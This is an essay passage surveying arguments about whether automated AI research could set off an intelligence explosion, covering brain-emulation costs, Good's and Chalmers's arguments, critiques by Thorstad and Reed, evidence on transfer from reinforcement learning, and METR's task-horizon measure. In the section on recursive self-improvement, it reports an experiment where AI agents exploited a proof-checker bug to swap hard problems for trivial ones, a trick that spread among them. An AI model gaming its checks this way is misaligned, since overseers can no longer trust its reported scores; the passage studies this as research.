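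The cost of mapping a brain has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm wiring diagram to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Much of the remaining cost comes from correcting errors. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and having people check the tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. Newer AI tracing methods make far fewer mistakes and, for pieces of brain of about a cubic millimetre, have cut the cost of checking to about that of imaging. Emulation now relies on progress in AI, the reverse of what its advocates expected.

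The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says that faithful emulation of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees, could be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as probably a few decades away. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that a Stanford project announced in November 2026 will train a model of the human brain on data collected over five years, but that questions remain about the project's feasibility and usefulness. The model will be a simulation rather than an emulation unless it also reproduces the brain's internal workings.

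By August 2026, AI systems were completing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision. No brain emulation has yet contributed to AI research, and researchers would have to solve most of the scientific problems in emulation before one could do any of this work.

### Uploading as a later stage or a fallback

Emulation may well come after an intelligence explosion, as one of its products. The LessWrong analysis estimates that even if AI matched people at all intellectual work tomorrow, emulating a human would probably take another year or more. AI could trace neurons and design experiments quickly, but laboratory-grown neurons need one to three months to mature, and researchers would want to test the method on mice before destroying a human brain. Scanning that brain within a year would take about 16,000 specialized microscopes. By then, emulations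 would compete with AI that was cheaper and still improving.

Mind emulations could matter more if governments halted AI development but allowed work on emulation to continue. People might then enhance emulations step by step until they surpassed humans. The analysis gives only about a 1% chance that the world agrees on such a halt and emulations prove useful during it, and this estimate is little more than a guess.

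Emulation would also be a fallback if machine learning stalled before producing some ability that AI research needs, such as research judgement. A faithful copy of a good researcher would have that ability even if nobody understood it. But the copy would have to learn and reason as the original did over months of work, which is much harder to achieve than a few seconds of realistic behaviour. Drugs, lack of sleep and even small genetic differences affect how people think and remember, so a copy whose synapses changed by slightly wrong rules might lose the researcher's judgement.

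## The argument that general intelligence is the one prerequisite

A machine could have every ability that research needs without being a copy of anyone's brain, if it had general intelligence, the ability to learn and perform well across the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Good's argument that such a machine would start an explosion is easier to test as a series of steps:

1. People will design an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
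2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The same reasoning applies to the new machine, to the one it designs, and so on.
6. Machine intelligence therefore rises rapidly to far above the first machine's level.

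Step 1 is a prediction, and steps 2 to 4 are hard to dispute if it comes true. The weak point is the move from step 5 to step 6, because the improvements could shrink even if every machine is better than the last. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain, then a 2.5% gain, and so on. Even if that series continued forever, no machine would be 22% more intelligent than the first one.

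### The household helper and the researcher

In 2011 Loosemore and his co-author Ben Goertzel, who were both trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), argued that the one absolute prerequisite is a human-level AGI that understands its own design. This requirement is lower than Good's. The AGI doesn't have to surpass everyone, because it could run on faster hardware and its owners could copy it.

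To start an intelligence explosion, an AGI has to be good enough at improving the design of intelligent systems. Loosemore and Goertzel point out that an AGI might be able to run a household but not do this work, which many people can't do either. If all AGIs were like this, progress would still depend on how deeply and quickly people think. In their view, the explosion starts when a well-qualified AGI begins work at an AI laboratory. They would count a rise from human level to 100 or 1,000 times that level as an explosion even if it took a century, which is far slower than the term usually implies.

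In practice, AI has taken over research piece by piece, so there may never be a clear point at which it becomes able to do a researcher's whole job.

An AI improving its own design would also need to understand it only well enough to choose promising changes and test them. People already improve AI models without fully understanding how they work. In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers argues that people don't need complete self-knowledge to design a system more intelligent than themselves, because machine learning and artificial evolution can produce intelligence by routes quite different from the human one.

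### Sandberg's seven limits

Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 study of brain emulation, asked an email list what limits how fast intelligence can amplify itself, and suggested seven possible answers. Loosemore and Goertzel were replying to him.

| Possible limit | Loosemore and Goertzel's reply | Weakness of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Countries would put money into AGI even if their economies were stagnant | Money cannot buy chips or power stations that nobody has built yet |
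| Investment | A working prototype would attract funds through commercial and military rivalry | The same |
| Gathering data by experiment | Research is short of scientists, so it has probably not also reached the limits of experimental speed | Both can hold research back at once |
| Software complexity | The AI could leave its software alone and move to faster hardware | Designing and making new chips is slow |
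| Hardware demands | An AGI that needed a supercomputer would be hard to copy, but only until hardware became cheaper | This concedes a slow start |
| Bandwidth | Separate AIs can work on separate problems, and a brain-like AI could exchange signals much faster than neurons do | Moving data between chips already holds back large models |
| The speed of light | Electronics could be 1,000 times faster than neurons before this mattered | It applies to machines built like brains, not to data centres |

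The reply about investment has held up best. When Loosemore and Goertzel wrote, investors showed little interest in AGI, but the two expected a boom like that of the internet in the late 1990s. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that investment in computing hardware has since grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade.

The reply about software is a large concession. If better software proved too hard to write, a software-driven explosion would be impossible, and the only remaining route would be through chip design and chip factories.

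The reply about hardware relies on copying, as the case for emulated researchers did. In a forum discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025), a co-author compared making copies of a talented researcher called Ava with hiring more people. Each new hire is likely to be less able than the last, while every copy is as good as Ava. A critic replied that a company of only Avas would share all her blind spots. Both points seem right, so each of the first few copies would probably add more than the thousandth.

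### Talent and the speed of experiments

The reply about experiments matters most, because thinking faster does not make a chemical reaction or a training run finish sooner. Loosemore and Goertzel accept that some processes cannot be sped up by adding more people. But they observe that companies complain about the cost and scarcity of research staff, not about nature being too slow. They argue that if the world had twice as many scientists, some of them would surely invent faster experiments. They conclude that experimental speed must still be well short of its limit, since it would be a strange coincidence if research had reached the limits of both talent and experimental speed at the same time.

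A well-run laboratory should usually be short of both researchers and experiments, because it divides its budget between them. If another dollar would achieve more when spent on researchers than on experiments, the laboratory should move money to researchers until an extra dollar achieves as much on either. AI companies fit this pattern, since they compete for researchers and spend billions of dollars on computing power for research.

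Loosemore and Goertzel's similar argument about the speed of light works better. Nothing balanced the slowness of neurons against the speed of light, so it would be a coincidence if brains were near the limits set by both.

Experiments could also become the main obstacle later, even if they aren't now. In the earlier example, a 100-day project has 70 days of coding and judgement and 30 days of waiting for experiments. If the coding and judgement became 1,000 times faster but the experiments did not, the project would still take just over 30 days, a 3.3-fold speed-up. For the whole project to go 1,000 times faster, the waiting would have to fall to about 43 minutes. Loosemore and Goertzel give good reasons to expect some reduction, such as that a clever experimenter might learn from several quick tests what others learn by waiting for a silicon crystal to grow. But they give no evidence for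 a 1,000-fold reduction, and their forecast of a thousand years of science in one year assumes that experiments don't become a significant limit.

Ord concludes that progress during an intelligence explosion would probably stop outpacing every exponential once people and AI systems could no longer shorten each cycle of the feedback loop. Progress could still accelerate greatly before then.

### Whether gains carry forward

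Chalmers fills the gap between steps 5 and 6 with a premise he calls the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs one 10% more intelligent than itself, the machine 49 generations after the first is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

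Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious threat to the thesis. He finds it less likely that people are already near the upper limit of intelligence, since evolution would have had to reach that limit only recently. To support the thesis, he compares Alan Turing with an average person. He considers the difference in their design abilities relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important.

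The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. If a score rises by 10% with every generation, its logarithm rises by a fixed amount, which is a shrinking percentage. The same machines would then show an intelligence explosion on the first scale but not on the second. Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit the ordinary idea of being far more intelligent than a person.

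In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) turns the thesis into a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence an AI system gains when it uses its intelligence to obtain more computing power or better algorithms. He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and keeps growing if k is above 1.

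Enrico Fermi's team ran the reactor at a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because it depended on a small share of neutrons that emerge after a delay. With the same k from the immediate neutrons alone, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI system that gains intelligence by rewriting its software could improve much faster than one that has to wait for new chips, even if each round brings the same gain.

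Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes for AI:

- **Below 1, progress fizzles.** If returns grow only with the logarithm of the work invested, 1,000 units of work bring a return of about 6.908. Reinvesting that return raises the total only to about 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.
- **Slightly above 1, growth is steady.** AI gradually speeds up the world economy, which might then double in somewhere between a month and a year, but no single system races ahead.
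- **Well above 1, with short delays, intelligence explodes.**

Yudkowsky favours the last outcome, partly because of human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if each gain in intelligence were far harder than the one before. An AI system could also use each gain to look for the next, whereas evolution couldn't use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to choose the next mutations. Yudkowsky calls his summary incredibly oversimplified, and the evidence is suggestive at best, because the time evolution takes may have little to do with how hard a problem is for engineers.

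### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI could approach human general intelligence. He disputes the claim that the predicted growth would follow, and therefore rejects the proportionality thesis.

He has two main objections to the Turing example. First, it comes from a single moment, when computing was new and the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it can't show that high returns would last through many generations. Second, it depends on equating intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed what he did. Both objections succeed, and the second also weakens Good's argument, since a machine that is more intelligent overall might not be a better designer.

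Thorstad also gives reasons to expect returns to fall. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Rapid growth can also stop unexpectedly. A 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing as it had been, but growth slowed.

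Replacing human researchers with AI would not make new ideas easier to find, but it could greatly increase the effort spent looking for them. Chip makers needed about 18 times as many researchers to keep up the same rate of progress in 2014 as in 1971. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, more spending and better algorithms together multiply effective computing power by about ten each year, enough to run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about fifteen months. In a software-driven explosion, only the algorithms would improve, at an estimated rate of about threefold a year, so the same increase would take a little over two and a half years, still far less than four decades. However, the calculation covers only the thinking part of research, and ideas in AI might become harder to find faster than ideas in chip-making did. The outcome depends on whether the added research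 effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which researchers have tried to estimate.

Another of Thorstad's arguments is weaker. He cites a survey in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. But chess and Go players are rated on the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means that the stronger player should score ten times as many points as the weaker one. Linear gains in Elo are therefore exponential gains in this ratio against a fixed opponent. This is an example of Chalmers's problem of measurement. A better test would measure how much more an improved system contributes to AI research.

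Thorstad argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion have not given strong enough evidence for it, not that it is impossible. The hypothesis he examines is also a strong one, in which machines become many times more intelligent than people. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson argue that a weaker version is much easier to defend and almost as worrying. AI that made ten years of progress in one year and then levelled off might never become 1,000 times as intelligent as a person, but it would still have caused an intelligence explosion.

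### Intelligence and its environment

François Chollet, an AI researcher, disputes Good's underlying assumption that intelligence is something a machine has by itself and can pass on in greater amounts to the machines it designs. Chollet thinks intelligence comes from the interaction of a brain, a body and an environment. If he is right, a better brain in the same surroundings may not be much more capable.

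Chalmers answered similar objections in 2012. If intelligence needs a body and a culture, engineers can give an AI system a robot body and put it among other intelligent systems, or simulate its surroundings as well as its brain. That would take more resources, but the rest of the argument would stay the same.

This reply shows that Chollet's objection doesn't rule out an explosion, but the environment could still slow one down, because a system that learns by acting has to wait for the results of its actions. For a system doing AI research, the relevant environment is mostly code, data and experiments, which AI companies already let their systems work with. The objection is then a version of the earlier one about experiments, since the system can learn only as fast as results arrive.

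Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. Thorstad quotes this definition as one way to make the concept precise. A system could know a great deal about AI research and still not be very intelligent by this definition. Whether learning inefficiently would hold it back depends on how often research demands skills that its training did not provide.

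### Beyond human level

Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system roughly as good as the median person at most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and do it in a tenth of the time or less. By their definition, AGI could be closer to Loosemore and Goertzel's household helper than to their researcher, because the median person cannot do AI research. But today's models already surpass people at many tasks, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman in many ways. It might be an excellent researcher before it can do everything an ordinary person can.

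They describe four routes from AGI to ASI, which could operate together: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of cooperating AGIs, and recursive self-improvement. Only recursive self-improvement is Good's loop. Millions of human-level systems running very fast might together amount to a superintelligence. General intelligence could therefore lead to superintelligence without an explosion, if people drove the growth by building more data centres.

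The report also lists seven possible barriers and leaves open how important each one is. Five of them are a shortage of training data, rising costs, harder research, deliberate slowdowns and the possibility that today's neural networks will prove inadequate. The other two bear more directly on general intelligence.

The abstraction barrier is a hypothesis by Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the report. Today's models learn mainly from concepts that people have already formed, and may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. A model trained only on what people knew before Isaac Newton would probably not arrive at general relativity. If the hypothesis is right, it would limit AI's ability to do science. It might matter less for AI research, where Genewein and colleagues attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs.

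Recursive self-improvement also requires a reliable way to distinguish better versions of a system from worse ones, and nobody knows how to build a practical test of general intelligence above the human level. The report describes an experiment in which AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let them swap hard problems for trivial ones. The trick spread quickly, although some agents protested. A self-improvement loop that rewarded their scores would have selected for cheating. Narrower goals, such as reaching the same performance with less computing power, are easier to check, so recursive self-improvement may work better on them than on general intelligence.

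### What "general" adds

Chalmers shows that the argument still works if "intelligence" is replaced with any capacity G for which more G brings a proportionate gain in the ability to create systems with G. If people can create a system with more G than they have, G will explode unless something intervenes. G might be programming ability, for example. Other abilities would rise too if they were correlated with G, or if systems with more G were better at building systems that had them. On this account, the explosion requires only G, and the range of abilities involved determines how much of the world it would affect.

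Yudkowsky likewise thinks that Good's condition "seems sufficient, but far more than necessary". Natural selection can't write a computer science paper, but it produced people, though by a naive estimate this took between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms. An AI system that searched far more efficiently than evolution might start an explosion even if it were worse at computer science than people, because it could use each improvement immediately. But Yudkowsky also allows that AI systems might contribute little until they can do computer science as well as people, just as mice would hardly do better than chance at redesigning mice.

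Loosemore and Goertzel describe a household helper that has general intelligence but starts no explosion because it lacks the skill of improving AI. General intelligence alone is therefore not enough. They avoid this problem by reserving the term "proper" AGI for systems that can compete with the best human minds, which makes research ability part of the definition.

Still, if a machine matches the best people at everything, nobody has to work out which abilities AI research requires, because the machine must have them all. A narrower system might lack an essential ability, and if it lacked even one, people would have to keep doing that part of the work.

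## Whether skill at AI research alone is enough

An AI system could have every ability that AI research needs and still be unable to treat a patient or run a shop. If such a system could start an intelligence explosion, starting one would not require general intelligence. The gains might stay within AI research, though, because better algorithms don't automatically make a system good at work it has never done.

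### A loop that runs on narrow skill

Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by dividing AI capabilities into narrow ones (C₁), which improve AI algorithms, and broad ones (C₂), which are useful across science and the wider economy. Better algorithms raise both, but only the narrow capabilities help improve the algorithms further.

Algorithmic efficiency, A, is high when training a model to a given level takes little computing power, so A doubles when the compute required halves. Ȧ is the amount by which A rises in a given time. An elasticity, written ε(Y, X), is the percentage by which Y changes when X rises by 1%. Algorithmic progress keeps accelerating, with no extra people or chips, if:

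ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C₁) × ε(C₁, A) > 1

In words, past progress has to speed up further progress enough, counting both its direct effect on research and its indirect effect through more capable AI researchers. The first term is the direct effect, which is well below 1 in most industries because good ideas become harder to find. The rest is the feedback loop, which multiplies the effect of better algorithms on narrow capabilities by the effect of narrow capabilities on research.

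Suppose the three elasticities are 0.4, 0.5 and 1.5. The sum is 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.15, so a 1% rise in A raises Ȧ by 1.15%. The growth rate of efficiency, Ȧ/A, therefore rises by about 11% each time A doubles. These numbers are only illustrative, but Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the real loop is still too weak to sustain itself.

The condition doesn't include broad capabilities, so in this model an AI system that never learned medicine could still drive an explosion in algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI research skill can be separated cleanly from broad capabilities, and they call this a strong simplification. They also consider a less favourable case, in which AI systems keep raising benchmark scores but don't find the breakthroughs that would let AI learn efficiently in unfamiliar settings.

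Uneven systems already seem to be speeding up AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, studied the effect at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own research work probably caused most of the increase. However, most of Anthropic's research still needed close human involvement in August, so the estimate doesn't show that such systems could run the loop alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

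AI research takes a wider range of skills than the term suggests. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* lists several, including coordinating dozens of parallel projects and running computing clusters the size of small cities. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that a shortage of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, because AI can learn from a great deal of published code but from few records of good research judgement. But an AI company can make such records itself. It can record its researchers' screens, watch its models fail at real research and build training tasks around the failures. To collect similar records in law or medicine, it would have to persuade other organisations to give it access.

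### When broad capabilities accelerate too

For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, Cunningham and colleagues add one more term to the condition, which they call a superelasticity:

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C₁) × ε(C₁, A) + d log ε(C₂, A) / d log A > 1

The elasticity ε(C₂, A) is the percentage by which broad capabilities (C₂) rise when algorithms (A) improve by 1%. The superelasticity is the percentage by which this elasticity changes when A rises by 1%. If the elasticity is constant, the superelasticity term is zero, and broad capabilities accelerate whenever algorithms do. If the elasticity falls as algorithms improve, the term is negative.

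In the example above, the other terms add up to 1.15. A superelasticity of −0.1 reduces the total to 1.05, so broad capabilities still accelerate, but less. With a superelasticity of −0.3, the total is 0.85, and each doubling of A would raise the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by 11% but lower the growth rate of broad capabilities by about 10%.

This could happen if more computing power were enough to make AI better than people at optimising algorithms, but a lack of data held AI back in other fields. Cunningham and colleagues' best guess for AI capabilities as a whole is a superelasticity close to zero, because capability has risen steadily with each multiplication of training compute. But they measure capability with an index of benchmark scores, and benchmarks tend to leave out work that is hard to grade. Pass-through to such work could be shrinking without affecting the index.

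### Reed's case that practice sets the pace

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, the policy researcher Tom Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research would not quickly produce superintelligence in every field. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects that AI systems improving themselves in an isolated data centre would keep raising their test scores without becoming much more capable in the outside world.

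Reed starts by claiming that AI systems, like people, become good at what they practise. Language models have outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam while still losing at noughts and crosses, which would be strange if a single underlying intelligence were improving. Companies also seem to fill such gaps one at a time. Mechanize, which makes training tasks for AI companies, describes an engineer spending a week on each task to correct one failure in a leading model.

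Reed also argues that AI companies lack the material for practising most kinds of work. The internet contains a huge amount of code, which is what programmers produce, but for most other jobs it contains descriptions, commentary and advice. A model that has read many strategy guides to the game Dominion can write another persuasive one without being able to win. He compares training on such material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

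He thinks learning more from each example would not help, because many tasks have no examples. For instance, he is fairly confident that no AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine's war effort.

Reed also doubts that simulation can fill the gap, because automated researchers can't judge a simulation of a task they don't yet understand. Even in programming, he points out, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the benchmark SWE-bench. Some data also doesn't exist until a product reaches its market. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, Reed argues that whether people will buy something depends on preferences and knowledge spread among millions of people, who reveal them only by acting.

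Reed concludes that AI will acquire most skills only as fast as people put it to work and companies collect the results. He doesn't think superintelligence is impossible. An AI company could build its own factories and record the workers, but he expects this would also be slow and expensive.

Reed's argument is weakest for AI research itself, where the companies already have a real setting for practice. He still expects a shortage of data to slow that research, partly because he doubts automated researchers will be good at finding new paradigms. His example from programming also supports his argument less than it seems to. Developers trained models against imperfect tests, and those models now write most of Anthropic's code, so a flawed measure can guide real improvement for a long time before it stops working.

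### How far training on checkable tasks carries over

Experiments can test Reed's claim about practice. AI companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. It works best when a program can check the result, as in mathematics and coding. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in those two fields.

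Some early results support Reed. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with their versions from before this training. On average, scores rose by 2.9 percentage points in the fields the training covered and fell by 3.2 points in other fields. The team then trained three copies of one small model, one on mathematics, one on coding and one on a mixture of other subjects, using 40,000 problems for each. Gains carried over between mathematics and coding, but not from either to law, finance or medicine. All these models were far smaller than the leading ones.

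Other research found wider transfer. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 models that were good at mathematics, and found that some but not all had also improved at other tasks. The kind of training may partly explain the difference. According to *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), reinforcement learning on mathematics has improved a wide range of abilities, whereas training a model to imitate worked solutions has helped much less outside mathematics.

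In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison. They trained copies of one small model by the same method, changing only the tasks and the source of the score. A program checked the final answer in mathematics, while a second AI model trained on human preferences rated the whole response in open-ended conversation. The table gives some of the resulting test scores, in per cent, and those of an existing model that other researchers had trained on many more questions.

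| Training tasks | Mathematics | Coding | Open-ended conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| 5,000 mathematics problems | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| 230,000 checkable questions from many fields | 77.0 | 85.4 | 30.3 |
| 5,000 conversation prompts | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics clearly improved conversation, but only about half as much as training on conversation did, and using 46 times as many checkable questions added almost nothing. By contrast, the model trained only on conversation did almost as well at mathematics as the one trained only on mathematics. Conversation is still an easy case, though, because another AI model can rate a reply in seconds.

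Surge AI, a company that sells training data, has tested whether training on some tasks improves a model's performance on others. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 363 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and other office work. None involved programming, but the share of problems the model solved on a hard programming benchmark rose by 5.8 percentage points. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a larger model on 1,700 coding tasks, and it improved on six coding benchmarks that were not part of its training. On one, which consists of 20 projects that take hours, it completed five projects instead of one.

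In both experiments, the models had learned to work more carefully, keeping track of requirements and checking their results against better evidence. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the models transferred "a way of finishing work", not knowledge of a field. Both papers appeared after Reed's essay, and they count against the idea that each skill needs its own practice. But a program could check every task in both experiments, so they are evidence of transfer only between kinds of work that a program can check.

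AI still lags at work that requires judgement. For METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had models design new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing tests is part of AI research, so poor transfer could hold back the narrow loop as well.

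To be sure that practice on a checkable substitute has helped with a task, someone must be able to judge performance on the task itself. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises this problem for research that is hard to evaluate. Making more work checkable is a partial solution. *VADE* (2026) attributes AI's slower progress in law and finance largely to the difficulty of checking answers, and presents a system that automatically builds checkable analysis tasks from the public sources that professionals use.

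### Why learning algorithms might travel better than models

Forethought, a research organisation, agrees that trained models generalise badly but argues that learning algorithms generalise well. DeepMind's AlphaZero algorithm mastered both chess and Go, even though a network it has trained on chess can't play Go. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna but also works for string theory. An explosion inside a data centre would therefore only have to produce an algorithm that could learn medicine quickly, not a model that already knew it.

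Reed doubts that automated researchers could recognise such an algorithm without a varied set of real problems to try it on. Forethought suggests developing it on mathematics and coding, then testing whether it can also learn World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and government computer systems. Researchers would keep revising the algorithm until it worked on tasks unlike those they had used to design it. This answers Reed's doubt well for work done on computers. AlphaZero offers less support for physical work, because chess and Go have exact rules, a clear winner and unlimited free practice.

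Data shortages might also stop the explosion before it produced the algorithm. Forethought doesn't expect the quantity of data to be a problem, because software progress means reaching the same capability with less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse data across many experiments.

It takes data quality more seriously. AI companies now pay experts to demonstrate their work. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models. Once AI surpasses the best experts, it will have to make better examples than any person could, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time.

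Forethought also expects what it calls a paradigm tax. Today's AI systems learned about the transformer, the neural network design behind language models, from millions of explanations and programs that people wrote. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist. New models might then be worse at research on the new design than on the old one, until AI had written enough training material or learned to manage with less.

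Forethought argues that these problems would make every step take longer by roughly the same proportion, so progress could still accelerate. For example, if successive doublings of software quality would otherwise take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, a 50% slowdown would lengthen them to 18, 13.5 and about 10 months. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

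This depends on the handicap staying about the same. If the three doublings took 1.5, 2 and 2.67 times as long, each would last 18 months and there would be no acceleration. The handicap could grow if good examples became harder to make as AI moved further beyond anything people can demonstrate. Forethought suggests the effect is probably small if progress hasn't slowed in fields where the data is already close to expert quality. Steady progress in those fields would be evidence about how large the handicap is today, but not about whether it will grow.

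### Learning from less and learning on the job

Forethought's case that narrow gains would spread depends on sample efficiency, or how much a system learns from a given amount of data or experience. Transformer contrasts a teenager, who can learn to drive in about 20 hours, with Waymo's driverless cars, which needed many orders of magnitude more practice. The comparison is a little unfair because the teenager has already spent years learning how objects and people move, but it shows that someone with the right background can learn a new skill from very little practice.

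Forethought thinks that AI will probably match or exceed human sample efficiency by the end of a software-driven explosion, and describes four ways to get there:

- Better algorithms for training models from scratch, although it is unclear how much their sample efficiency has improved so far.
- Better in-context learning, in which a model picks up a skill from the material in front of it. This already takes far fewer examples than training does.
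- Synthetic data, with which AI turns a little real experience into a lot of practice.
- A large search for an entirely new approach.

Continual learning, or learning on the job after training, is a closely related ability. The weights of today's models usually stay fixed once training ends, so a model can take notes during a project but doesn't gain experience the way a person does. A continual learner could start as a novice in a hospital or factory and improve through its own successes and mistakes.

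One obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites what a system already knew. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company to build agents that learn continually. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports Sutton's view that this forgetting is "totally curable". Both founders also call synthetic data "a big mistake", because the world is far more complex than any simulator. They agree with Forethought that better learning algorithms are possible, and with Reed that AI must learn from the real world.

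Cunningham and colleagues allow that a narrow system might make this breakthrough by accident. While trying to raise its benchmark scores, it could discover a highly sample-efficient algorithm that keeps updating a model during use. Each algorithmic gain would then improve broad capabilities more, and narrow progress could quickly become broad.

### Collecting experience from the economy

Even an AI that learns efficiently needs data to learn from. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras, AI would have about 300 years of experience of every job within four months. Reed told Transformer that he expects the process to go less smoothly. He suspects that even if everyone at the chip maker TSMC wore a camera, the first attempt would fail, and that many such delays would add several years.

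Companies may also refuse to share their data, because it often protects them from competitors. Forethought replies that AI companies could offer very high prices, or train a separate model for each firm's exclusive use. Once one firm in an industry had adopted AI, its competitors would find it hard to refuse to do the same. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most of the work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. That estimate excludes much of the economy, since schools, courts and many hospitals face little such competition.

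### From algorithms to drug development

Suppose a company has an AI system that excels at designing algorithms and wants it to develop drugs. The system has read the published research, and its careful working habits carry over to drug research, as Surge AI's experiments suggest they might. It could immediately help analyse data or predict which molecules will bind to a protein, because laboratories can check such predictions fairly quickly.

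The system would know less about decisions that rarely appear in papers, such as when to abandon a promising compound. Recordings of 1,000 drug developers over four months would contain many of these decisions. But if a drug takes ten years from first idea to approval, each recording would cover only one-thirtieth of a project, so the system would see thousands of choices but not most of their outcomes. Drug companies' archives would be more useful because they cover whole projects, including unpublished failures, but the companies would have to share them.

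Simulation could help more here than in Reed's example of a market. A drug's effect on the liver doesn't depend on customers' preferences, so an accurate simulator could in principle predict it. Nobody has a simulator of the human body accurate enough to replace clinical trials, and building one would take many measurements from real tissue and patients. AI could help plan those measurements, but laboratories and clinics would still have to make them.

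For the rest, the system would have to learn from trials. Suppose each round of trials takes three years and the results of one round determine which drugs go into the next. A system that needs ten rounds to become good at choosing drugs takes 30 years. If a better learning algorithm cuts that to two rounds, the system takes six years. Running more trials at once would provide more data in each round, but each round would still take three years.

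Some questions would take much longer to answer. Transformer gives the example of waiting 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing, and reports that both sides mostly accept such delays. AI progress need not wait for those answers. During the six years of drug trials, the company could use its research system to train many generations of better models, but none of them could get results from the patients any sooner.

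## Writing code and carrying out long research tasks

After a researcher has an idea, someone has to write the code, run it, debug it and keep going until there is a result. AI has taken over more of this work than of any other part of AI research, and outsiders can measure this part best.

### How METR measures long tasks

The most widely cited measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results. The curve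 can be written as:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

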